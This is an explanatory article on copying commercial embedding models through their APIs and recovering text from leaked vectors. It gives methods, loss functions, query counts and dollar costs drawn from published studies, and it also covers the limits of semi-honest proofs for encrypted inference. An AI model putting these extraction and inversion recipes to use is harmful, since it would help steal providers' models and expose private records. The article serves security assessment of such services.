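# Copying Embedding Models Through Their APIs, and What Semi-Honest Privacy Proofs Leave Out

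## Embedding services, model copying and the semi-honest assumption

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model called an encoder computes for an input such as a sentence or a picture. Developers train the encoder to give similar inputs vectors that are close together. OpenAI, Google and other companies sell access to encoders through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send in a text and receive its vector. The encoder stays on the provider's machines.

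An embedding model can be copied even if it never leaves the provider's servers. Anyone who collects enough texts and their vectors can train a second encoder to produce much the same vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes how researchers did this to sentence encoders in 2023 and to commercial embedding models in 2025. Cryptographers have designed ways to run models on encrypted inputs, so that the provider never sees the customer's text and the customer never sees the model. Their proofs mostly assume that everyone follows the protocol, and papers in the area commonly exclude model copying from their scope. Judging a service requires the vocabulary of both fields, which use some of the same words differently.

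### What the API returns

According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, a request to the model text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 decimal numbers by default, plus the model's name and a count of tokens (word fragments) for billing. The larger model returns 3,072 numbers. Google's guide for the Gemini API, *Embeddings*, also lists 3,072 as the default. It describes Google's newest encoder as putting text, images, audio and video into one shared space, so the vector for a sentence can lie near the vector for a photograph.

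Both companies recommend comparing vectors by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. OpenAI scales its vectors to length 1, so the similarity can be calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Google's guide uses three questions as an example: "What is the meaning of life?", "What is the purpose of existence?" and "How do I bake a cake?" Suppose an encoder returned only two numbers for each question, giving (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The similarity of the first two questions would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and that of the first and third would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

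Search works the same way on a larger scale. The customer embeds all its documents once and stores the vectors in a database. The customer's program then embeds each query with the same encoder and returns the documents with the highest similarity. For classification, the customer can embed the class names and pick the one nearest to the input. OpenAI's guide, for example, sorts food reviews by whether they lie closer to the word "positive" or the word "negative". The other common method is to train a linear head, a final layer that multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a constant to give a score for each class. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) lists as one advantage of sentence embeddings that only this small linear part needs training. If the provider runs the head as well, outsiders may see only scores or a single label, which give a copier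 much less information than the embedding would.

### Where model copying came from

Model extraction means using a model's replies to queries to build a copy of it or recover some of its parameters (the numbers set by training). The provider's model is called the target model. The idea is older than embedding services. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who can send test messages to a filter and see whether each gets through. The spammer wants a message that passes with as few changes as possible and doesn't need a full copy of the filter. For a linear filter with continuous features, though, finding that message involves estimating the filter's weights.

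The spammer starts with one blocked message and one that passes, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time. When the verdict flips, the feature changed last must have a nonzero weight. A binary search then narrows down the value at which the verdict flips. From a point near that boundary, the spammer changes each remaining feature separately until the verdict flips again, and the size of the change gives that feature's weight relative to the first. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Lowd and Meek proved that with yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, even finding which features matter is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. Their spammer could still find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

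The modern field dates from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which attacked commercial services that returned a confidence value along with each label. A logistic regression model forms a weighted sum $w \cdot x + \beta$ of $d$ input features and reports the confidence $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x+\beta)})$. Inverting this function gives $\ln(p/(1-p)) = w \cdot x + \beta$, a linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown parameters, so $d+1$ random queries are, with high probability, enough to solve for all of them. On Amazon's service, the attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds for a model that recognised digits, which the researchers had trained in their own account as a stand-in for a victim's. Decision trees don't provide such equations, so the researchers used the confidence values to identify paths through the tree and searched for new paths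 query by query. This took 1,150 and 4,013 queries for two trees on the service BigML.

They also tried the obvious countermeasure of returning labels alone. Their attacks still produced copies that matched the targets on more than 99 percent of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. The number of queries needed to copy a model therefore depends heavily on how much each reply contains, and an embedding API returns 1,536 numbers per reply, compared with one for a two-class logistic regression. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes the usual attack on an encoder, which doesn't require solving equations. The attacker queries the API, collects the inputs and returned vectors into a dataset, and trains a new model on it.

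Extraction differs from inversion, in which an attacker who holds somebody else's vector tries to recover the text behind it. Song and Raghunathan used inversion to recover between 50 and 70 percent of the input words from popular sentence embeddings. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks, likewise separates attacks that yield a model from attacks that yield data. The distinction matters when a provider lists its protections. Differential privacy, for example, limits what a model can reveal about any single training record, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that it gives no guarantee against extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

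### What the copier is after

Copying a model can mean very different things. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) set out the now-standard classification of the possible aims.

Good task performance is the easiest goal. For example, a shop that wants to stop paying for every product search needs a copy that finds the right product about as often as the target model does. The copy doesn't have to make the same mistakes as the target.

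Fidelity is the degree to which the copy's outputs match the target's, right or wrong, on a chosen range of inputs. A spammer who tests drafts offline on a copied filter needs fidelity, because the copy has to make the same mistakes as the original. Jagielski and colleagues measured it as the share of inputs on which both models pick the same label, but left other measures open. For embeddings, the natural measure is the similarity between the copy's vector and the target's vector for the same input. A copy can have very low fidelity by this measure and still search exactly as well as the target, because rotating all of an encoder's vectors together leaves the similarities among them unchanged. The shop can use such a copy by re-embedding its catalogue, but someone who has stolen a database of the target's vectors can't search it with the copy until they work out the rotation. High fidelity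 is also hard to reach by training alone. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which a copier with the full training data and training settings reached at most 93.4 percent.

Functional equivalence requires the same output on every possible input, including inputs no customer would ever send. An attacker might want this to examine the model's inner workings for traits its owner never meant it to learn. Jagielski and colleagues achieved it for two-layer networks, given very precise outputs. They also proved that it can take infeasibly many queries. A network can output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, and a copier has to find that fraction by chance to learn what the network does there. In their construction, a two-layer network of width $3k$ takes on the order of $p^k$ queries to copy, where $p$ is the number of values each input feature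 can have. For 8-bit pixels and $k = 10$, that is $256^{10}$, or about $10^{24}$.

For many networks, no number of queries can recover the exact parameters. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, one can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing any of the network's outputs, so the two versions can't be distinguished by querying them. Logistic regression coefficients can't be rescaled this way without changing the outputs, which is why Tramèr and colleagues could recover the actual coefficients.

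Even official summaries blur the distinction between these aims. NIST reports that exact extraction of machine-learning models is impossible, but omits that this applies only to certain kinds of network. It describes a functionally equivalent model as one with similar performance on the task, which is a far weaker property. It also calls functionally equivalent extraction NP-hard, but Jagielski and colleagues proved NP-hardness for checking whether two networks are equivalent, given the weights of both. These results don't make a particular encoder safe, because they concern worst cases and the shop in the example needs only good task performance.

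### Four kinds of attacker

The aims say what the attacker wants. What the attacker can do is a separate matter, and for judging a service the useful divisions are these:

- A passive observer sees vectors, or pairs of texts and vectors, that the service made for others, and sends no queries. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes one attack that builds a stand-in for the encoder from a small leaked set of such pairs. The pairs need not even leak, because OpenAI tells customers that they may share their embeddings online.
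- A sender of ordinary queries submits valid inputs and chooses all of them before seeing any reply. The random inputs that recover a logistic regression are ordinary queries, and so is a file of a million sentences sent off for embedding.
- A sender of adaptive queries also submits only valid inputs, but picks each one in the light of earlier replies, as the spammer does in the binary search of Lowd and Meek.
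- A client who deviates from the protocol sends messages that the rules do not allow. This matters mainly for encrypted services, where client and server exchange many intermediate messages that a client could tamper with.

A client that sends adaptive queries may be hostile, but none of its messages break the protocol's rules. It can look to the provider like any other paying customer.

Papers do not always distinguish between these attackers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) assumes a "passive adversary" who has obtained stored vectors and wants to recover their text. But this adversary may also query the embedding API with inputs of its own choosing, and the attack relies on this throughout. The attacker first uses ordinary queries to train an inversion model on a public collection of some 8.8 million web passages and their vectors. Given a stolen vector,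 the model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker then uses adaptive queries to improve the guess, each time embedding it, comparing the result with the stolen vector and writing a better guess to embed next. This continues for up to five rounds, stopping early if the similarity no longer improves.

Elaasar and Lopes later describe the attack as passive "with respect to the victim's pipeline". This is accurate because the company whose database leaked sees no traffic, but the embedding provider sees an account sending guess after guess. From text-embedding-3-small vectors, the attack recovered 47.4 percent of a set of short health-related instructions word for word, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. A reader who takes "passive" at face value will assume that a thief with a leaked database and no API account could achieve that rate. The paper includes no run that stops at the first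 guess, so readers can't tell how much of the 47.4 percent depends on adaptive queries.

### Encrypted services and the parties they assume

Secure inference, or private inference, means running a provider's model on a client's input without revealing either side's secret to the other. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveys such systems for transformers, the type of network behind most text encoders. It defines private inference as a protocol in which the server learns nothing about the input and users learn nothing about the model "apart from inference results". For an embedding service, the inference result is the embedding, which is what a copier trains on.

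Homomorphic encryption, one of the main tools, lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. For example, the client encrypts 3 and 4, the server adds the ciphertexts without learning either number, and the client decrypts the result to get 7. An encoder consists largely of additions and multiplications, so in principle a server can run all of it this way, though other functions in the network, such as exponentials, need special, computationally intensive methods. Many designs add or substitute secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking shares, one for each party. Modulo 100, for instance, 7 might be split into 52 and 55, and neither share alone reveals anything about the 7.

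A semi-honest party, in older usage honest-but-curious, follows the protocol exactly but keeps everything it sees and computes whatever it can from that. Li and colleagues call this the common assumption in their field, suited to parties who already trust each other to some degree. A proof under this assumption shows, roughly, that a party can learn no more from the messages it receives than from its own input and output. Cryptographers also call such a party passive, but unlike the passive observer described above, who sends nothing, a passive client in a cryptography paper has an account and sends inputs to the model.

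A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. Li and colleagues find existing systems less resistant to such parties. They give the mild example of a participant who refuses to send its data, in which case the computation fails but the data stay private. An altered share is more worrying, because the server may not detect it and may return a result computed from a number that no honest client would have sent.

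Suppose a vendor advertises an encrypted embedding service with a proof of security against semi-honest clients. The proof does not cover a client who tampers with shares, because semi-honest clients follow the protocol by definition. It also gives little assurance against a customer who sends a million well-formed sentences and trains a copy of the model on the returned vectors, because it allows every client to receive its output. An assessor of this or any other security claim needs to know which of the four attackers it covers, what the others can obtain, and how much it would cost them.

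## Estimating what it costs to copy a service with ordinary queries

In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied OpenAI's best embedding model and that of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, for less than $300 each. They sent only ordinary queries, taken from a public collection of web passages and search questions. On a broad set of search tasks, their best copies scored about 11 percent below the originals. The loss was under 2 percent when a copy embedded only the questions and searched passages embedded by Cohere's own model.

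### What each reply gives away

A classifier that returns one of 1,000 labels reveals at most about 10 bits per query, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. The signs alone of the 3,072 numbers in a vector from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large could carry up to 3,072 bits. The true figure is lower because the numbers are correlated, but the gap is still very large. A vector is also better training material than a label because it shows how far off the copy's answer was and in which direction, not only whether it was right.

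Customers often shorten vectors to save storage. OpenAI trains its model with Matryoshka representation learning, which lets customers drop numbers from the end of a vector and lose only some accuracy. According to LLM Gateway's *Gemini Embedding 2* page, Google's current encoder likewise offers vectors of 768, 1,536 or 3,072 numbers. Offering shorter vectors does little to stop a copier, who can request the full length at no extra charge because the providers bill by the token. A provider could sell only short vectors, but its honest customers would also get the less accurate product.

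Vectors also remain useful to a copier after quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. Suppose a provider rounds every number in a 3,072-number vector of length 1 to one of 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. The numbers are typically about 0.018 in size and the rounding errors about 0.002, so the rounded vector still has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the original. Tamber and colleagues trained on full-length, unrounded vectors and did not measure how much shortening or rounding them would slow a copier.

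Providers also publish facts that help a copier choose a starting model. Cohere put the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) for its model embed-english-v3.0 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The tokenizer's code identifies it as that of BERT, an encoder Google released in 2018. Like BERT large, the bigger of BERT's two standard versions, Cohere's model accepts at most 512 tokens and returns 1,024 numbers. Tamber and colleagues concluded that Cohere had probably started from BERT large or something close to it. They could not make a similar guess for OpenAI's model, which accepts 8,192 tokens.

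Cohere has released its model's vectors for several standard research datasets, including the one that Tamber and colleagues used for training. Anyone can download these vectors instead of querying the API.

An attacker can work out which encoder a search service uses even if the service returns only documents and no vectors. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, the attacker knows the document collection and has a list of candidate encoders. The attacker sends a question, notes which documents come back, and eliminates every candidate that would have retrieved a different set. The researchers' queries included odd inputs, such as strings of random letters. Once one candidate is left, the attacker can buy text-vector pairs from that encoder's provider.

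### Collecting the pairs and training the copy

The copier first needs texts. Tamber and colleagues used MS MARCO, a dataset of 8.8 million web passages and 809,000 questions people had typed into Bing. They wanted both kinds of text because an encoder may treat them differently. For example, Cohere's API asks the customer to declare whether an input is a search query or a document. After removing passages that duplicated the start or end of others, they set aside 400,000 passages and 100,000 questions for checking progress, which left about 8.7 million texts for training. OpenAI's vectors for these take up about 107 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

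The researchers next chose two starting models, BERT base, with 110 million parameters, and BERT large, with 340 million. Both already encode a good deal about English, so they only have to be trained to arrange texts as the target does. For each copy, the researchers put "Query:" or "Document:" in front of the text in place of the setting in Cohere's API.

The copy's vectors must also be the same length as the target's. BERT base produces 768 numbers per token, which the copy averages over the whole text, but OpenAI's model returns 3,072. The researchers added a linear layer, a matrix that turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, and trained it along with the rest. Only the long vectors can be compared with the target's own, but someone who only wants a search engine can discard the layer after training. On six test collections, the 768-number vectors searched about as well as the long ones, with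 average scores of 53.8 and 53.3 for the copy of OpenAI's model.

Finally, training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the copy is from the target and that the training process tries to lower. Write $t_i$ for the target's vector for text $i$, $s_i$ for the copy's vector, and $n$ for the number of texts in a training batch. The cosine loss is

$$L_{\text{cos}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i\cdot s_i}{\lVert t_i\rVert\,\lVert s_i\rVert}.$$

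This is the negative of the average cosine similarity. If the target returns (0.8, 0.6) for a text and the copy returns (0.6, 0.8), that text contributes −0.96, while a perfect match would contribute −1.

The alternative is a contrastive loss, which also compares the copy's vector with those of other texts in the batch:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(t_i,s_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\text{sim}(t_j,s_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\text{sim}(s_j,s_i)/\tau}}.$$

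Here sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes the correct vector, $t_i$, from the others. The loss falls as $s_i$ moves closer to $t_i$ relative to the other vectors.

Both approaches came from work on image encoders. StolenEncoder, by Liu and colleagues in 2022, minimised the distance between the two models' vectors. In 2023, Sha and colleagues introduced the contrastive loss in an attack called Cont-Steal and argued that it worked better than minimising squared distance. Dziedzic and colleagues copied sentence encoders the same year but, as Tamber and colleagues point out, they assumed the copier knew the target's architecture and training data, and did not test the copies on search.

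Tamber and colleagues compared the losses by training BERT base on 100,000 of Cohere's vectors. The cosine loss gave an average score of 52.1 over six test collections, while the contrastive loss gave 47.1 with $\tau = 0.05$ and only 21.2 with $\tau = 0.01$. One possible reason for the lowest score is that the loss gets close to zero too early. In a batch of 256 texts, each vector is compared with its correct target and 510 other vectors. If the target is more similar than each of the others by 0.1, the loss at $\tau = 0.01$ is $\ln(1+510e^{-10}) \approx 0.02$, so training has almost nothing left to improve even if the copy's vector is still far from the target's. At $\tau = 0.05$ the loss is about 4.2. Sha and colleagues didn't report their temperature, and a well-chosen one might close the gap. The cosine loss is easier for a copier to use because it has no temperature to choose.

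### How good the copies were

The scores here are nDCG@10, a standard measure of search quality on a scale from 0 to 100. It counts relevant documents among the first ten results, giving less credit to those ranked lower. If a question has one relevant document, ranking it first scores 100 and ranking it third scores $100/\log_2 4 = 50$.

Tamber and colleagues tested each copy on search, using it to embed only the questions, only the passages, or both, while the target embedded the rest. They ran the tests on TREC-DL, whose questions and passages come from MS MARCO, and on 17 collections from the BEIR benchmark, ranging from biomedical papers to financial questions. The copies had trained only on MS MARCO, so BEIR shows how well they handle unfamiliar material.

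| What embeds the texts | Cohere, TREC-DL | Cohere, BEIR | OpenAI, TREC-DL | OpenAI, BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model only | 71.1 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| BERT large copy, questions only | 71.2 | 51.9 | 69.1 | 47.4 |
| BERT large copy, passages only | 71.6 | 47.3 | 69.9 | 49.7 |
| BERT large copy, both | 71.8 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| BERT base copy, questions only | 70.6 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 45.6 |
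| BERT base copy, passages only | 71.5 | 46.2 | 70.5 | 47.4 |
| BERT base copy, both | 71.4 | 45.9 | 68.6 | 43.5 |

On familiar material, the copies of Cohere's model did as well as the original. On BEIR, the BERT large copies kept an average of about 89 percent of the target's score when they did both jobs. The loss was larger on FEVER, which tests retrieval of evidence about factual claims. Cohere's model scored 89.0 there and its copy 70.7. On a collection of duplicate questions from the website Quora, the scores were 88.7 and 83.9.

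Much of the loss disappears when the copy of Cohere's model embeds only the questions. On FEVER, for example, its score rises to 87.8. Tamber and colleagues suggest that errors compound when the copy embeds both sides. This can't be the whole explanation, because embedding only the passages barely helped for Cohere, while for OpenAI it worked better than embedding only the questions. A provider can't judge its exposure from a single score, because a copy that makes a mediocre search engine by itself can work very well with an existing index.

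The researchers also varied the amount of training data for BERT base, testing on TREC-DL with the copy doing both jobs. The copy of Cohere's model scored 67.5 with 100,000 pairs, 69.8 with 400,000 and 71.4 with all 8.7 million. The copy of OpenAI's model scored 59.4, 64.9 and 68.6 with the same amounts. Training on 100,000 pairs from Cohere therefore produced a better copy than training on 400,000 from OpenAI, both in absolute terms and relative to the target.

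Their explanation is that Cohere's model and the copies both started from BERT. This is plausible, but two targets are too few to confirm it, and OpenAI's model differs in other ways, such as returning three times as many numbers. The gap between the two targets narrows with more data and a larger copy. Copies trained on 100,000 pairs reached 95 percent of Cohere's score and 83 percent of OpenAI's, while BERT large copies trained on all the data reached 89 percent of both targets' scores on BEIR. Hiding the starting model therefore seems to make a cheap copy worse but do little against a copier who can afford millions of queries.

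### The bill at late-2026 prices

Tamber and colleagues estimated that their pairs cost $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. They trained on a single graphics processor, which they priced at $0.74 an hour. BERT base took 104 hours, or about $77, and BERT large took 268 hours, or about $198. A BERT large copy of OpenAI's model is the most expensive combination, at $286 in total, and a BERT base copy of Cohere's is the cheapest, at $145.

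Their smaller runs cost far less. Training on 100,000 pairs took about six hours and cost $4.44, and the pairs cost less than a dollar from Cohere. Including the texts they set aside for checking, the total was roughly $9 for a copy that reached 95 percent of the target's score on familiar questions. These figures exclude wages and failed runs, which could easily exceed all the other costs for a commercial copier.

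Dividing the query bill by the price per token gives a token count that can be repriced at current rates. At OpenAI's $0.13 per million tokens, $88 pays for about 680 million tokens, or 74 per text. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page still listed that price in November 2026 and still called the model its most capable encoder. *All Cohere Embed Plans & Pricing*, from the price-comparison site CostBench, gives Cohere's prices as of August 2026, and Maxim AI's *gemini embedding 2* page gives Google's. The bills below are approximate because each company's tokenizer splits the same text differently.

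| Model | Price per million tokens | Bill for 680 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | $0.02 | $14 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | $0.13 | $88 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | $0.10 | $68 |
| Cohere Embed 4 | $0.12 | $82 |
| Google Gemini Embedding 2 | $0.20 | $136 |
| Google Gemini Embedding 2, batch | $0.10 | $68 |

The batch price is for customers who can wait for their results, as a copier usually can. Tamber and colleagues did not try to copy Embed 4 or Gemini Embedding 2, and copying those models may take more pairs or a larger starting model. Ten times as many pairs from Google would still cost about $680 in batch mode, although training on them would take much longer.

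Collecting the pairs is also quick. OpenAI lets accounts one step above the free tier send a million tokens a minute, so sending 680 million tokens takes about 11 hours. Accounts in the highest tier listed can send ten million a minute and finish in just over an hour if they pack many texts into each request.

### Converting an open model's vectors

A copier can avoid most of the training by starting with a good open-weight encoder, whose parameters anyone can download, and learning only how to convert its vectors into the target's. If $g(x)$ is the open encoder's vector for text $x$, the copier finds the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that bring $g(x)W + b$ as close as possible to the target's vector. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, solves for both directly.

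This takes few pairs. If the open encoder returns 1,024 numbers, each number in the target's vector depends on 1,024 weights and one constant, so 1,025 pairs are the minimum, and a few thousand more help average out errors. At 74 tokens per text, 10,000 pairs from text-embedding-3-large cost about 10 cents.

The method works only if different encoders arrange texts in similar ways. Gorbett and Jana (*Ventriloquist LLMs*, 2026) tested this with encoders from OpenAI, Cohere and Google and two open ones, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and E5-Mistral. They trained a linear head on one encoder's vectors, froze it, and gave it converted vectors from another encoder. If the conversion is good, the head should classify these almost as accurately as the first encoder's vectors.

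Accuracy often changed little after conversion. It fell by at most 0.3 points from about 99 percent in sorting encyclopedia entries by type, and by at most one point from about 92 percent in sorting news by topic. The weakest clear results came from converting Google's vectors into Cohere's, which lowered accuracy from 97.0 to 91.2 percent on TREC, a test of question types, and from 65.0 to 56.8 percent on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and where guessing scores 33. The paper lists even larger drops on MNLI for two conversions from Qwen, but these may not be real, because it lists the original accuracy as 87.9 for both, while another table lists 62.4 and 77.6 for the same two target encoders.

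In these tests, Gorbett and Jana fitted each conversion on texts from the task itself. They then repeated some of the tests with conversions fitted on Wikipedia articles and film reviews. Accuracy was 71–86 percent on news topics, compared with 92–93 percent for the original heads, and 58–66 percent on question types, compared with 95–97 percent. Adding 128 texts from the task raised these ranges to 88–89 and 81–87 percent. A copier who knows what an index contains can therefore get a much better conversion by choosing similar texts, and can choose them before seeing any replies.

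A conversion that works for classification may be too rough for search. A head that sorts news into four topics only needs each vector to fall on the right side of a few boundaries, while a search engine must pick one passage out of thousands of similar ones. Gorbett and Jana did not test search with converted vectors. A linear conversion also can't add distinctions that are missing from the open encoder's vectors. The 10-cent copy is therefore best treated as a first attempt, which a copier could refine with the training described above. HELIX, a protocol for private inference, relies on the same kind of conversion.

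### Copying without sending any queries

A passive observer may have some of the target's text-vector pairs from a leak. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker with 500 to 8,000 such pairs. The attacker adds a linear layer to an open encoder and trains the layer on the leaked pairs. The loss combines the squared distance between the two encoders' vectors with the squared difference between the similarities they assign to each pair of texts in a batch.

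The attacker wanted to recover text from other leaked vectors, and the copied encoder could produce as many new text-vector pairs as needed to train an inversion model. Huang and colleagues found that this made the recovered texts closer in meaning to the originals than training on the leaked pairs alone. With 8,000 pairs from an older OpenAI encoder, similarity in meaning rose from 0.28 to 0.48 on one dataset. With only 500 pairs from an open encoder, it rose from 0.06 to 0.20. The attack mostly failed to recover full sentences, but in clinical notes it identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80 to 99 percent accuracy.

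Some observers have vectors but no texts, for example after stealing a database that stored only embeddings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that vectors alone can be enough to translate from an unknown encoder's space into a known one's. Their method, vec2vec, needs a large set of vectors from each encoder, but the two sets can come from entirely different texts.

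The method relies on different encoders producing clouds of vectors with much the same shape, so that one cloud can be fitted onto the other. Small networks carry the vectors of both encoders into a shared space and out again. Several conditions guide the training:

- Translated vectors should be hard to tell apart from real ones. A second set of networks, the discriminators, tries to separate the two, and the translator trains against them.
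- A vector that goes into the shared space and straight back out should come back almost unchanged, and so should one translated into the other encoder's space and back.
- Two vectors that are similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

The translator was useless in the researchers' tests when they left out the round trip between the encoders, the last condition or the discriminators in the shared space.

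Jha and colleagues trained translators on a million vectors from each encoder. For each of 8,192 texts, they checked whether the translated vector was closer to the known encoder's vector for the same text than to any other. Between text encoders, this succeeded for 82 to 100 percent of the texts. With CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text, the success rate ranged from 0 to 72 percent. On medical records, which look very different from the Wikipedia-based training data, the rate was 1 percent for one pair of encoders and 100 percent for others.

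The attack's success also depends on the number of stolen vectors. For one pair of encoders, the success rate was 1 percent with 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, 81 percent with 50,000 and 92 percent with a million. A small company's database may therefore hold too few vectors for the attack to work.

The researchers also ran an inversion method on translated vectors from 50 emails from Enron, the energy company. For the best pair of encoders, a language model judged that the output revealed some information about the original email in 80 percent of cases. That is a generous standard. For one email to someone called John about trades on a particular date, the output was "future transactions may await John G".

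The translator works in both directions, so in principle the observer can also roughly copy the unknown encoder by embedding a new text with the known encoder and translating the result. Jha and colleagues tested matching between vectors of the same text, which is easier than finding a passage that answers a question. All their encoders were public. How well such a copy would search a database of embeddings from a commercial API is an open question. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations.

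### Why copy a model when good ones are free

Many strong encoders are free to download, so somebody who just wants a good search engine, like the shop that wants to stop paying for product search, has little reason to copy a commercial one. Tamber and colleagues cite Arctic-Embed, an open family of encoders from 2024. One version, built from the same starting model as their smaller copies, scored 55.1 on the search tasks of MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embeddings. The OpenAI and Cohere models they copied scored 55.4 and 55.0. The free model was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's on that benchmark, while the $286 copy was 5.8 points behind on BEIR.

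Those rankings are two years old, and a provider should check current ones for its customers' languages and subjects before relying on this argument. A clear lead in, say, Japanese legal search gives copiers a reason to copy a provider's model that general rankings don't show. Open encoders remove one motive for copying, but they also lower the cost for anyone with another motive, because they give a copier better starting models and make linear conversion possible.

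One such motive is to search an existing index. A different encoder, however good, is usually useless for this. When Jha and colleagues compared untranslated vectors from encoders with different starting models, they found the right match about 0 percent of the time. A copy avoids this problem, and Tamber and colleagues note that a customer who has one also gets faster answers, pays no fee per query, and keeps its queries on its own machines. The customer may also want to keep an old index working after the provider retires the encoder. For instance, according to LLM Gateway, Google's current encoder produces vectors incompatible with those of its predecessor, gemini-embedding-001.

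An owner who still has the original texts can instead embed them again with another model. At text-embedding-3-large's price, $286 would cover about 30 million passages of the length used in the experiment. Copying a model to rescue an index therefore makes financial sense mainly for very large collections. A thief who has only the vectors can't embed the texts again, and needs either the target model or a copy of it.

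An attacker might also copy a model to help invert embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes trained their inversion models on MS MARCO, the same passages that Tamber and colleagues used, so an attacker can buy one set of pairs and use it for both copying and inversion. With a good enough copy, the attacker could also test successive guesses offline, and the provider would see only the original bulk queries. Elaasar and Lopes did not try this, and errors in the copy would probably make the attack less successful.

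A copy can also help someone manipulate search results. Tamber and colleagues describe an attacker who writes passages that rank highly for a chosen question on the copy, expecting them to rank highly on the target too. The attacker can use the copy's parameters to calculate how each change of wording moves a passage's vector toward the question's, instead of paying the provider to test each version. The researchers didn't measure how often such passages would succeed on the target.

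Finally, competitors may want a starting point for their own model. Tamber and colleagues joined OpenAI's and Cohere's vectors end to end and trained one BERT large copy on the result. It averaged 57.7 on six test collections, compared with 56.7 for a copy of Cohere's model alone and 55.0 for a copy of OpenAI's. Both originals scored higher, at 59.1 and 60.2, but a competitor could train the combined copy further on its own data.

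## Measuring what adaptive queries add

Tamber and colleagues chose all their texts before seeing any replies. A copier who chooses each text based on earlier replies might need fewer, and a provider who relies on a query cap has to know how many fewer. The reduction depends mostly on how much each reply contains. Adaptive queries can reduce the number needed about a hundredfold when a service returns only labels, but they don't reduce it at all when the target is a linear map that returns its full output. A text encoder returns its full output but is far from linear, so neither result establishes how much adaptive queries would help in copying one.

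### Copying from labels alone

Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is above a secret threshold. The copier can test any score but sees only whether the filter blocks it. The copy's error, $e$, is the share of scores on which the copy and the filter disagree, if all scores are equally common.

After $n$ random tests, the copier knows that the threshold lies between the highest score that passed and the lowest that didn't. That gap is about $2/n$ wide on average, so guessing its midpoint leaves an error of at most about $1/n$. Reaching an error of $e$ therefore takes about $1/e$ random tests, or 1,000 for $e = 0.001$. Spacing the tests evenly in advance would roughly halve the number. Binary search needs only about $\log_2(1/e)$ tests. The copier tests 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the reply, and halves the gap every time, so ten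 tests shrink it to 1/1,024.

The difference comes from how much the copier learns per test. A label carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely beforehand, as they are for every test in a binary search. A random test late in the process almost always falls outside the gap, where the copier already knows the answer.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) links model extraction to active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner picks the examples it wants labeled. Any active-learning method that can make up its own inputs can also be used as an extraction attack, with the same number of queries.

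The argument carries over to a linear classifier, which takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns only whether $w \cdot x$ is positive. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, proved upper and lower bounds for both kinds of copier. Random examples cost on the order of $d/e$ labels, and adaptive queries on the order of $d\log(1/e)$. For embeddings of 1,536 numbers and an error of 0.001, this gives

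$$\frac{d}{e} = \frac{1{,}536}{0.001} \approx 1.5 \text{ million}, \qquad d\log_2\frac{1}{e} \approx 1{,}536 \times 10 \approx 15{,}000.$$

These figures omit constant multipliers, so the true numbers could be several times larger or smaller. The bounds also assume a boundary that passes through the origin and inputs from a log-concave distribution, such as the bell curve. Real embeddings may not fit either assumption. The lower bound makes sense because fixing 1,536 weights to about ten bits each takes some 15,000 bits, and each label supplies at most one.

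Experiments suggest that the multiplier for adaptive queries is small. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 input features. They stopped when the copy's weight vector was within 0.0001 of the true one, with both scaled to length 1. This took 900 queries, which is close to $64\log_2(10{,}000)$, or about 850. At the same rate per feature, a classifier with 1,536 features would need about 21,600 queries.

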